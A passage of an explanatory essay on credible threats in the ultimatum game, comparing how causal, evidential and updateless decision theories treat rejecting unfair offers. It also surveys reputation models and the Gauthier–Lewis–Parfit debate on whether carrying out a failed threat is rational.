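# Credible threats to punish unfair offers in bargaining, under causal and updateless decision theories

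## What is the ultimatum game, and when is a threat credible?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game for two players. One proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player accepts, they divide the money that way; if not, neither gets anything. Game theorists like the game because it reduces bargaining to one offer and one answer. A player who is certain to reject small offers will probably not receive any, but once a small offer has arrived, rejecting it only loses that player money. Theories of rational choice differ on whether a rational agent can threaten to reject small offers and expect the other side to believe it. The answer affects how agents of different kinds will divide the gains from a deal.

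In the version used here, the *Proposer* offers the *Responder* x dollars out of 10, where x is a whole number and at least 1. If the Responder accepts, she gets x and the Proposer keeps 10 − x. If she rejects, each gets zero. This outcome is the *no-deal point*, which is what the two sides have if they reach no agreement. They play once, both know the rules, and each cares only about their own money. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne 2004) states that last assumption explicitly, and it is a strong one. According to Osborne, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first experiment on the game in the late 1970s, with economics students in Cologne. He also reports that human Responders often turn down low offers, but the theory still starts with players who want only money.

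The game can be drawn as a tree. The Proposer moves first, choosing among ten branches, one for each offer from 1 to 10. Each branch then splits in two, and the Responder ends the game by accepting or rejecting the offer. If the Responder accepts an offer of 1, the Proposer gets 9 and the Responder gets 1. If the Responder accepts an offer of 4, the Proposer gets 6 and the Responder gets 4. If the Responder rejects any offer, both get 0.

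The game models trades in which neither side has anyone else to trade with. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth 5,000 dollars to the seller and 8,000 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The total gain is 3,000 dollars at every such price, so the price only determines how they divide it. If a rival buyer would pay 7,500, the seller could refuse anything less, and if a similar car were for sale nearby at 5,400, the buyer would never pay 7,000. Without these alternatives, no outside fact determines the price. A buyer who will not pay more than 5,300 is then offering the seller 300 of the 3,000 dollars, the same share as 1 dollar out of 10.

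In real haggling, unlike in the game, people make counteroffers and have reputations to protect. Osborne notes that a chance to make a counteroffer can make the result less one-sided. Yudkowsky thinks the game fits even better where a union can shut down a company, or where the parties trade things other than money, because competing offers are scarcer still. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why all these cases are hard to predict. Whatever price the two sides settle on, at least one of them would have accepted something worse rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it.

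### Why every split is an equilibrium

A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing a game. The Proposer's strategy is a single number, the offer. The Responder's strategy must include an answer to every offer the Proposer could make, even those he never will, so it is a list of ten answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such lists, such as "accept everything" and "reject anything below 5".

Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. It is natural to require this of a prediction, since a player who could do better would have a reason to depart from it. In the ultimatum game, however, every possible split can result from some Nash equilibrium.

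For any x, the strategies "offer x" and "accept x or more, reject anything below x" form an equilibrium. If x is 7, the Proposer keeps 3 dollars. He would get nothing if he offered less and keep at most 2 dollars if he offered more, so he has no reason to change. The Responder gets 7 dollars. She would get nothing if she rejected that offer, and changing her answers to other offers would make no difference, because the Proposer is not making them. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so a split of 3 to 7 is an equilibrium. The same reasoning works for 9 to 1, for 5 to 5, and even for an offer of 10, where the Proposer keeps nothing but would also get nothing from any lower offer.

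The weakness of these equilibria is that the Responder's plan can include rejecting offers she never receives. Planning to reject 6 dollars loses her no money as long as the Proposer offers 7, and he offers 7 only because she plans to reject 6. If he did offer 6, she would have to choose between 6 dollars and nothing. In *Award ceremony speech*, presenting the 1994 prize in economics to Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Mäler called such threats empty because players often have no interest in carrying them out if the situation they were meant to prevent arises.

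Selten's remedy was a stricter kind of equilibrium. A *subgame* is the part of a game that starts at some point in the tree and includes everything that can follow. A pair of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game and any subgames that play never reaches. Selten introduced the idea in 1965 as "perfect equilibrium", and renamed it in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he used "perfect" for a stricter condition. According to that later paper, the original purpose was to exclude equilibria that depend on unreasonable behaviour in parts of the game that play does not reach.

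In a short game, we can find such equilibria by *backward induction*, which means solving the last decisions first. The Responder decides last. If she is offered 1 dollar, she can have 1 dollar or nothing, so she accepts, and she accepts every other offer up to 10 for the same reason. Of the 1,024 lists of answers, only "accept everything" remains. The Proposer can foresee this, so he offers 1 dollar and keeps 9.

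The result depends slightly on which offers the rules allow. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Subgame Perfect Application*, also divide 10 units but let the Proposer offer zero. A Responder who is offered zero gets nothing whether she accepts or rejects, so she may do either. The Proposer offers 0 if she would accept it and 1 if she would reject it. In Osborne's version, money is infinitely divisible, and the only subgame-perfect outcome is an offer of zero, which the Responder accepts. If she rejected zero but accepted any positive amount, the Proposer would have no best offer, because he could always offer half as much and she would still accept. In each version, the Responder gets the smallest amount the rules permit or the next smallest.

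Backward induction assumes that the Responder will reconsider her plan when she receives an offer. This assumption does not appear in the game's normal form, a table listing every pair of strategies with its payoffs. Selten's *Reexamination* paper points out that one cannot tell from such a table which equilibria are subgame perfect. For that one needs the game tree, which shows when each player decides. Rubinstein explains in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* that in the tree, a player considers her plan at the start and again at every point where she has to act. The threat to reject 6 dollars therefore fails because the Responder is assumed to reconsider it once she has the offer. A Responder who did not reconsider could carry out the threat.

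### Threats, warnings and promises

A party's *fair share*, written F, is the amount it regards as its due. F is 5 dollars unless stated otherwise. A *fairness threat* is a Responder's threat to reject any offer below her fair share, either always or with some probability. A threat is *credible* if the other side has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out when defied.

Much of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). A *commitment*, in his sense, fixes what a player will do and visibly gives up the freedom to do otherwise. A player who commits early gets the advantage of moving first, and the other side can only adapt. A *threat* is a conditional commitment: if you do this, I will do that, even though I would plainly rather not when the time comes. Threats are therefore naturally suited to the player who moves second, who in the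 ultimatum game is the Responder.

The clause "even though I would rather not" distinguishes a threat from what Schelling calls a *warning*, which announces something one would want to do anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is normally a warning, while telling him that you will shoot him is normally a threat. Suppose the buyer offers 4,900 dollars for the car, which is worth 5,000 to the seller, and she says she will refuse. This is a warning, and the buyer needs to know only what the car is worth to her in order to believe it. If he offers 5,300 and she says she will refuse that too, she is making a threat, because refusing would cost her 300 dollars. In this case, the better he knows what the car is worth to her, the less reason he has to believe her.

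A *promise* is a commitment to another party, who can hold the promiser to it or release them from it. Bargainers need promises whenever an agreement leaves somebody a reason to cheat later. Schelling's example is the legal "right" of a corporation to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, because it could not bind itself to repay. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out that a successful promise has to be kept, while a successful threat is never carried out. Threats are therefore very attractive when others believe them. If the Proposer knows that the Responder is certain to reject offers below 5, the Responder never has to reject anything.

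Some threats work only when paired with a promise. Schelling observes that pursuing spies relentlessly will not make them give themselves up unless those who come forward also get immunity. The threat to reject unfair offers also comes with a promise to accept an offer of 5. The Responder will want to keep that promise, so only the threat raises a problem of credibility.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the threatened side. Schelling argued this against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa. A Responder who refuses an offer of 1 dollar gives up 1 dollar and costs the Proposer 9. One who insists on 9 dollars and refuses an offer of 8 gives up 8 and costs him only 2. If the Proposer is sure that she means it, he will give in either way, since a dollar is better than nothing. Schelling conceded that relative damage matters once there is some chance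 that the other side will ignore the threat by mistake, because the threatener may then have to carry it out and bear the loss. Apart from this, a threat's effectiveness depends on the certainty that it will be carried out, which helps a greedy Responder as much as one who wants an equal split.

One way to guarantee that you will do something you would rather not do is to change your incentives so that you prefer to do it. Schelling imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 including the forfeit, so he would walk away, and he can show the seller the contract to prove it. The bet is a *commitment device*, an outside arrangement that removes an option or attaches a penalty to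 it.

A Responder could do the same. Before the Proposer makes his offer, she deposits 5 dollars with a third party, who will keep the money if she accepts less than 5. If the Proposer then offers 4, accepting would leave her a dollar worse off than refusing. She now prefers to refuse, so her threat has become a warning. To protect a fair share of 5, the deposit has to exceed 4, the largest offer she means to refuse. If she had deposited only 3 dollars, the Proposer could offer 4, knowing that she would accept it, lose her deposit and come out 1 dollar ahead. She would do no better than a Responder with no deposit, and the third party would keep 3 dollars.

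Such devices have weaknesses. For example, the seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Where no enforceable bet is available, people stake their reputation with future partners, or send an agent who has no authority to concede. Schelling also advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because "I will reject anything below 5" is harder to back out of than "I will reject anything insulting", and the other side knows this. But the players of a single anonymous ultimatum game have no deposit, agent or reputation, so any credibility a Responder's threat has must come from the way she makes decisions.

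### Judging the choice before the offer and after it

Suppose the Proposer can tell exactly how the Responder will answer each offer. Before he makes one, she can compare whole plans. "Accept everything" will bring her 1 dollar, and "reject anything below 5" will bring her 5. Once an offer of 1 has arrived, accepting it brings her 1 dollar and rejecting it brings nothing. Both calculations are correct. The first compares plans that influence the offer, and the second compares two answers to an offer already made. The tougher plan does better only because the Proposer can anticipate it. If he chose his offer without regard to how she decides, the plan to reject would only lose her money.

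Theories of rational choice disagree about which comparison is the right one. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, given what she now knows. A Responder's answer cannot change an offer that the Proposer has already made, so under CDT she considers only the money that her answer will bring. Yudkowsky, who calls CDT the academic standard, says such a Responder would accept 1 dollar.

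Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, conditional on her performing it and given what she now knows. She treats her act as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what follows, so EDT and CDT can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In the ultimatum game, the Responder has already seen the offer, so her answer gives her no new evidence about it, and she accepts the dollar as she would under CDT.

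A *policy*, like a strategy, is a complete rule that assigns an act to each thing an agent might observe, here an answer to each possible offer. An agent who chooses between policies picks the rule that is best as a whole and then gives the answer it assigns, even when that answer, taken alone, loses her money. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) makes this precise by judging every policy from the agent's viewpoint before she observed anything. A Responder who chooses this way can refuse 1 dollar without having put down a deposit, but her policy of refusing gets her a better offer only if the Proposer can tell in advance what kind of agent she is.

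## Will an agent who reasons causally reject an unfair offer?

Suppose the Responder follows CDT and the Proposer has just offered her 1 dollar. The argument that she will accept runs as follows:

1. The Proposer has made his offer and cannot change it.
2. Nothing the Responder does now can affect what he offered.
3. If she accepts, she gets 1 dollar. If she rejects, she gets nothing.
4. She cares only about her own money, and her answer has no effects beyond this game.
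5. A rational agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value.

So she accepts, and a Proposer who knows all this offers 1.

The first three premises are the rules of the game, and the last is CDT itself. The remaining premise, that nothing else is at stake, is rarely true of real bargaining. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an online essay, describes a case designed to make it true. The players sit alone in their rooms and use Twitter accounts with made-up names that change after every game, so nobody can learn who rejected what. Anyone who would still turn down a cent there must either care about something besides money, such as not being treated unfairly, or reject CDT.

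The Proposer's reason for offering 1 doesn't affect the Responder's choice under CDT. Perhaps he predicted that she would accept, and would have offered 5 to someone he expected to refuse. She may know this and wish she were someone he expected to refuse. But under CDT she considers only what her answer will cause, and it cannot change a prediction he has already made.

### Why evidential reasoning gives the same answer

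EDT agents often do better than CDT agents when somebody has predicted their choice, so one might expect an EDT Responder to hold out for more. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives formulas for the two theories that differ in only one term. In both, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by a probability and adds up the results. EDT uses P(outcome | act), the probability of the outcome given the news that she performed the act. CDT uses P(outcome | do(act)), the probability of the outcome if we set her act by hand and change nothing that the act does not cause.

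These can differ if the offer is hidden. Suppose the Proposer predicts, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether the Responder will insist on 5 dollars. He seals an offer of 5 dollars in an envelope if he thinks she will insist, and an offer of 1 dollar if he thinks she won't. Before opening the envelope, she has to say whether she will accept any offer or only offers of at least 5 dollars.

Under EDT, insisting is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, because people who insist usually find $5 in the envelope. Taking anything is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $5 = $1.40, so she insists. Under CDT, she reasons that the envelope already contains either $5 or $1. If it contains $5, both answers bring her $5. If it contains $1, taking anything brings her $1 more, so she takes anything. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, insisting is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning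 that it is evidence that the envelope contains $5 but does not cause it to.

The envelope is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts 1,000,000 dollars in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave behind 1,000 dollars that are in plain view. An EDT agent leaves the 1,000 dollars, and a CDT agent takes both. According to Arbital, both agents take everything if the closed box is made of glass and they can see the million. Leaving the 1,000 dollars would no longer be good news to the EDT agent, who already knows that the box is full.

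The ultimatum game is like the version with the glass box. The Responder has already seen the offer of 1 dollar, so she accepts it under EDT too.

### Penalties that someone else enforces

A CDT agent can still make a credible threat if she acts before the Proposer does, because her action can then cause a better offer. For example, if she will forfeit a deposit of more than 4 dollars, as described earlier, by accepting less than 5, a Proposer who knows this will offer 5. Without the deposit she expects only 1 dollar, so she would pay any fee below 4 dollars to set it up.

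The same device works for greedy demands. In *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, Adam and Becky have $100 to split, and Becky can promise to pay a friend $10,000 if she accepts less than $99.99. Adam then does best to offer her $99.99 and keep a cent, unless he has made a commitment first.

Suppose Becky has no such friend, and vows privately that if she accepts too little, she will throw all her money away. According to the essay, this fails for a CDT agent because once she has accepted a cent, she faces a second decision about whether to throw the money away or keep it. Throwing it away can no longer get her a better offer, so she keeps it. She can foresee this when the offer arrives, so the vow gives her no reason to refuse, and Adam can foresee this as well.

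She could add a second vow, to punish herself for breaking the first, but she would have no reason to keep that one either. However many vows she adds, she would always rather skip the last penalty. The friend solves this problem because he wants the 10,000 dollars and will make her pay.

A Responder with a strong conscience might find breaking a vow so unpleasant that she would rather lose the money. She would then be a CDT agent who cares about something besides money, and the fourth premise would not hold for her. Philosophers disagree about whether keeping the vow could be rational without that feeling, but under CDT it is not.

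### Rejecting today for better offers tomorrow

Now suppose the Responder plays an endless series of games, and each new Proposer knows how she answered the earlier ones. Rejecting 1 dollar today may cause better offers later.

Whether rejecting is worthwhile depends on her *discount factor*, δ, which is the value to her today of a dollar received one round later. If she accepts 1 dollar today and in every later round, the total is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If she rejects today and receives 5 dollars in every later round, the total is worth 5δ/(1 − δ). Rejecting is at least as good if 5δ ≥ 1, which means that she values the next round's dollar at 20 cents or more today.

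It takes more patience to reject better offers. Suppose that once a Responder accepts less than 5, Proposers see her as weak and offer her 1 from then on. If she rejects an offer of 4, she gives up 4 dollars now and gains 4 dollars in every later round, which is worthwhile only if δ is at least 1/2. For offers of 2 and 3, the thresholds are 1/3 and 3/7. A Responder with a δ of 0.3 would reject 1 dollar but accept 2, so Proposers could offer her only 2.

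All this assumes that Proposers pay attention to her record. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, studied a similar problem, in which an established firm can start costly price wars to keep competitors out of its markets. If the series of competitors is endless and the firm is patient enough, they found an equilibrium in which the firm would fight any entrant, so nobody enters. They also found one in which everybody enters and the firm never fights, and uncountably many more in which it would fight only in some markets. Similarly, if every Proposer will offer 1 regardless of her record, the Responder should accept every time. Repetition therefore makes it possible for a CDT agent to reject unfair offers, but does not guarantee that she will.

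Central banks have a similar problem. They want reckless banks to believe that nobody will rescue them, but when a large bank is about to fail, rescuing it is much more convenient. Other banks will then expect to be rescued too. As Arbital observes, the director who makes the decision may have retired by the time that happens. In that case, the later effects of a rescue give him little reason to refuse it.

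### When everyone knows which round is the last

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) showed how much depends on whether the series ends. A chain store has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market. If one enters, the store either shares the market or fights a price war that hurts both. We can turn this into a series of ultimatum games by allowing Proposers only two offers, 5 and 1. Offering 1 corresponds to entering the market, and rejecting that offer to fighting.

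Suppose there are twenty rounds and everybody knows it. In round 20 the Responder has no later Proposer to influence, so she accepts 1 dollar, and the Proposer therefore offers 1. In round 19 she knows she will get 1 dollar in round 20 whatever she does now, so she has no reason to reject, and the Proposer offers 1 again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so she gets 1 dollar each time, even if she values future money as much as present money.

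The conclusion is hard to believe. It implies, as Milgrom and Roberts point out, that even if the firm had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still be certain that the firm was about to stop. Selten himself did not expect well-informed players to behave this way. He called the conflict between the theory and plausible behaviour a paradox, and thought explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

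According to Milgrom and Roberts, the argument depends on *common knowledge* of the firm's preferences, meaning that everyone knows it would rather share a market than fight, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Rosenthal proposed that players should instead assign their own probabilities to every later choice in the game, as they would in a decision problem with one player. A CDT Responder who thinks later Proposers will probably judge her by her record has a good causal reason to reject 1 dollar, so the paradox does not follow from CDT alone.

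*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a very small doubt about a player's motives is enough to make reputation matter in repeated play. In our version, let p be the probability that the Responder is *tough*, meaning that she enjoys rejecting low offers. Otherwise she is *ordinary* and wants only money. In the last round, an ordinary Responder accepts 1 dollar and a tough one rejects it. The Proposer therefore expects 9(1 − p) dollars from offering 1 and gets 5 for certain from offering 5, so he offers 5 only if p is greater than 4/9.

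With two rounds left, a smaller p is enough. Suppose p is 1/4, so that a Proposer in the last round would offer 1, and an ordinary Responder is offered 1 in the first of the two rounds. If ordinary Responders always accepted such an offer, the last Proposer would conclude from a rejection that she was tough and offer her 5. She would give up 1 dollar and gain 4, so she would want to reject. But if ordinary Responders always rejected it, the last Proposer would learn nothing from a rejection and would still offer 1, so she would lose a dollar by rejecting.

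In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, she rejects with probability 5/12, given these numbers. Since tough Responders always reject, the total probability of rejection is 1/4 + 3/4 × 5/12 = 9/16. A rejection then raises the next Proposer's estimate that she is tough from 1/4 to 4/9. This makes him indifferent between his two offers, and he offers 5 a quarter of the time. She is then indifferent between accepting and rejecting, because by rejecting she gives up 1 dollar for a one-in-four chance of gaining 4.

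The Proposer in the first of the two rounds therefore expects only 9 × 7/16, or about 3.94 dollars, if he offers 1. He offers 5 instead, because the Responder might be tough and even an ordinary Responder might imitate a tough one. The possibility of a tough Responder would not have been enough on its own to make him offer 5.

With n rounds left, Proposers offer 5 if p is greater than (4/9)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With nine rounds left, a p of one in a thousand is enough, so in a series of twenty rounds the first twelve Proposers would all offer 5 to a Responder who is almost certainly ordinary. Kreps and Wilson show that this is essentially the only equilibrium if rejecting an offer never makes a Responder look less tough. But an impatient ordinary Responder, with δ below 1/5, accepts the first low offer she gets.

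This can work even when nobody doubts that she is ordinary. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, a firm faces two competitors who both know that it would rather not fight. The firm does not know whether the second competitor knows this, so it would fight the first to avoid revealing it to the second. The first competitor realises that the firm would fight, and stays out.

An ordinary Responder in these models rejects an offer because doing so will bring her better offers later, never just to keep her word. In Schelling's terms, this makes her threat a warning. In the last round, no better offers can follow, so she accepts.

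### Rewriting oneself

An agent who could change how she makes decisions might not need a friend or a future. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a CDT agent who is about to face Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor makes its prediction, somebody offers her a binding commitment to take only the closed box. Yudkowsky and Soares say she would eagerly accept, because the commitment would greatly improve her chance of winning the million. A computer program that can edit its own code could make such a commitment by itself.

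Suppose the Responder is a program of this kind and the Proposer is about to read her code. If she first rewrites herself to reject anything below $5, he will read the new code and offer $5 instead of $1. The rewrite causes a gain of $4, so under CDT she should make it. She would do better still by rewriting herself to reject anything below $9, if he is sure to give in.

To make her threat credible, she has to stop using CDT both to answer offers and to decide whether to edit her rule for answering them. If she changes only the rule, an offer of 1 will give her a reason to change it back, and the rewrite will be no better than the private vow.

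It also matters that the agent chooses after the threat is in place. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who blackmails an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. He has read the agent's source code and can predict its actions perfectly. He has also written a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will deploy it only if he is quite sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is deployed, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million or more. The researcher foresees this, so he deploys the virus.

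In another version, called Retro Blackmail, the agent can rewrite itself only after the researcher has obtained its original code. A CDT agent declines to do so, because a rewrite could not causally affect a prediction based on the old code.

The same thing can happen in the ultimatum game. Suppose the Proposer copies the Responder's program on Monday, and she can rewrite herself on Tuesday to reject unfair offers. On Wednesday he uses the copy to predict what she will do, including whether she rewrote herself, and then makes his offer. On Tuesday she reasons that she can't change the copy, so the rewrite will lose her a dollar if he is going to offer 1 and gain her nothing if he is going to offer 5. She therefore leaves her program alone, and the Proposer predicts this and offers 1. He would have offered 5 to an agent whose Monday program was going to rewrite itself on Tuesday.

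Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the kind of successor that a CDT agent would write. For this successor, the moment of its creation has a "magical significance". It would reject 1 dollar from a Proposer who had examined the successor's code, but accept 1 dollar from a Proposer who had examined only its CDT parent and predicted what the parent would write. The two Proposers might be equally good at predicting it. A defender of CDT can reply that the successor should treat them differently, because the parent's choice of code affected only the first Proposer's prediction. But then a Proposer who prefers to pay 1 dollar only has to get a copy of the parent's code before the parent writes the successor.

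A CDT Responder might pay almost 4 dollars in the morning for a bond that will stop her from accepting less than 5. If the bond turns out to be void and the Proposer, knowing this, offers 1 dollar in the afternoon, she will accept it. These choices are consistent, because in the morning a commitment would have caused a better offer, and in the afternoon a rejection would only cost her a dollar. Having valued the commitment in the morning gives her no reason to honour it in the afternoon, so she won't unless something else holds her to it.

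## Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

A *failed threat* is one that the other side has defied, so that the threatener must either carry it out at a cost or back down. Suppose the Responder decides to reject anything below 5 dollars. She has no deposit at stake and will play no later games, and the Proposer offers her 1 dollar anyway. Under CDT, her earlier decision gives her no reason to refuse the dollar. Some philosophers think it does give her one, because they accept a principle of roughly this form:

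*If it is rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry it out, as long as events have gone in one of the ways the planner allowed for.*

We can call this the *bridge principle*, since it leads from the rationality of a plan to the rationality of an act. The last clause allows the Responder to reconsider her plan if something unexpected happens, such as discovering that she is a dollar short of her bus fare home. But a low offer is not unexpected, because she knew when she made the plan that the Proposer might defy her.

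A plan can be worth adopting even if it will probably fail. Let q be the probability that the Proposer defies the Responder's threat and offers $1, and suppose he otherwise offers $5. Before the offer, her plan to reject low offers has an expected value of 5(1 − q) dollars, while accepting everything is worth $1. The plan is better whenever q is below 4/5. If q is 0.7, the plan is worth $1.50, even though she will get nothing seven times in ten.

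It now looks rational to adopt the plan but irrational to carry it out, which cannot be right if the bridge principle is true. Some have argued that rejecting the dollar is rational after all, others that adopting the plan was never rational, and others that the bridge principle is false.

### Gauthier's argument for retaliating

Philosophers first debated this question in connection with nuclear weapons. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, describes a case made famous by Gregory Kavka. An enemy will probably launch an all-out attack on your country unless you really intend to retaliate. You want only to minimize total harm. Forming the intention would probably prevent the attack, but if the attack came anyway, retaliating would only add to the harm. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, mainly discusses whether one may intend to do something morally wrong, but the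 same difficulty arises when only the threatener's own aims matter.

David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that retaliation would be rational. On MacIntosh's reconstruction, Gauthier thought that rational agents should choose the best dispositions they can, but need not choose the best act each time. An act is rational if it comes from a disposition that the agent did best to adopt, even if the act makes things worse. He also held that nobody can rationally intend to act irrationally, so a rational agent could not sincerely threaten to retaliate if retaliating were irrational. Since she does better by making the threat, Gauthier concluded that retaliating must be rational.

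MacIntosh observes that this sounds like a bad argument, because it moves from "it would be good for her if this were true" to "it is true". That inference would be a mistake about the weather, but he suggests on Gauthier's behalf that rationality may be different, because what counts as rational may depend on what serves the agent's aims.

MacIntosh credits Mark Vorobej with another objection, that even if we should judge dispositions, which one is best depends on when we judge them. Before the offer, the Responder does best to be disposed to reject 1 dollar, but once she is offered it, she does best to be disposed to accept. So even by Gauthier's standard she should drop her old disposition and take the money. Gauthier answered that the Responder allowed for failure when she adopted the plan, and would be counting it twice if she considered it again. MacIntosh replies that the two calculations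 differ, because before the offer the plan could still bring her 5 dollars, and now it can't.

### Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

Edward McClennen developed a similar view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which distinguishes two ways of dealing with one's own future choices. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do at each later point, discards every plan she would abandon, and adopts the best of the rest. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and follows it because she has adopted it.

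In the ultimatum game, a sophisticated Responder reasons by backward induction, so she has to pay for a deposit if she wants an offer of 5. A resolute Responder gets the same offer without paying, provided the Proposer can tell she is resolute. This saving is a large part of the appeal of resolute choice, but a critic can say it proves only that resoluteness is useful. Whether it is rational to refuse the dollar is still in dispute.

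Kavka's *toxin puzzle* (1983) isolates the disagreement. In the version in Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, so you are unlikely to fool him. By eight, the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin will not change that.

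Kavka thought that drinking the toxin could not be rational. If you agree, and expect to be rational in the morning, you can't intend at midnight to drink it, so you don't get the million dollars. The Responder is in the same position. She can say "I will reject 1 dollar", but if she expects to accept the dollar when it is offered, she doesn't intend to reject it, and a perceptive Proposer will know that.

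Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. He imagines that you could have yourself strapped to a couch before midnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. If that were the only way to convince the scholar, the million dollars would be worth an unpleasant night. But you could get the same million without the night on the couch by making up your mind to drink. Gauthier therefore thinks it mad not to be the kind of person who would drink. His opponent agrees that you would be better off as that kind of person, but still sees no reason to drink the toxin at eight.

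### Judging the plan and the act separately

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, rejected the bridge principle. Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that one can, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts. In a genuine case of this kind, Lewis thought, one should form the intention but not retaliate. He found it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one, but saw no contradiction. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, took Gauthier's side, arguing that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

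Lewis noticed a difficulty for his own position. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so to form a real intention to reject 1 dollar, the Responder might have to make herself want to reject it. Rejecting it would then get her something she wanted. Lewis answered that this desire would clash with all her others, so satisfying it would be rational only in a very thin sense. MacIntosh disagrees. He thinks these cases show that it can be rational to change one's preferences, and that an agent who has done so can retaliate rationally in the ordinary sense. In bargaining, such an agent would be like the Responder with a strong conscience, who cares about something besides money.

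Derek Parfit held, with Lewis, that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes a robber who threatens to start killing Parfit's children unless he opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him do it, realises that threats are now useless, and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, and his insanity is still protecting his family, but burning the manuscripts does no good. If acts were rational because they came from useful dispositions, burning the manuscripts would be rational too, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

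He also questions Gauthier's claim that a good policy requires the acts in question. To get an offer of 5, the Responder only has to be disposed to reject anything lower. Actually rejecting an offer does nothing to secure the 5 and is an unwelcome side effect of the disposition. One can therefore welcome the disposition without endorsing every act it leads to.

A defender of the bridge principle might answer that people who believe it do better than people who don't. Parfit replies that a belief can benefit the people who hold it and still be false. If a demon rewarded everyone who believed that acts are rational only when performed by someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie, those believers would benefit greatly from a false belief.

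Gauthier agrees about beliefs, because truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how we form them, but he denies that acts have any such standard. He thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both what it makes possible and what it leads her to do. An act is then rational if it results from such deliberation. Parfit disagrees about acts. He thinks that once the Responder has been offered a dollar, whether she has most reason to take it doesn't depend on how useful her way of thinking has been, whereas Gauthier thinks it partly does.

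### Gauthier changes his mind

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier kept his view of the toxin puzzle but withdrew his defence of deterrence. He starts with a promise, which he calls an *assurance*. Two farmers would both gain by harvesting together. One farmer's crops are ready next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer can offer only his word that he will help in return. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters. If he chooses each act by its future consequences, he won't return the help. His neighbour knows this, so both harvest alone.

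Gauthier wants the farmer to be able to give his word and keep it, but not to be bound by every foolish promise. When the time comes to keep a commitment, he asks the agent to compare two things:

1. How well she now expects her life to go if she does the best she can while keeping the commitment.
2. How well she would have expected it to go if she had made no such commitment at all.

If the first is at least as good as the second, she should keep the commitment. If it is worse, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her.

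Gauthier compares keeping a commitment with never having made one, rather than with having made the best one. He imagines offering 100 dollars for something that its owner would have sold for 50. If it is worth 100 to the buyer, he should still pay after receiving it, because the deal leaves him no worse off than no deal. Otherwise sellers could never trust a buyer who might later decide that he had offered too much. But suppose a woman promises to meet a friend tomorrow, forgetting that she herself needs the day to prepare for an important interview. She may break the promise, because keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had promised nothing.

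The toxin passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. So does a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver around is a stranger. He has no money with him, but promises her a large reward if she drives him home. He cannot lie convincingly. If he never does what will be worse for himself, she can tell that he won't pay once he is home, so she has no reason to take him.

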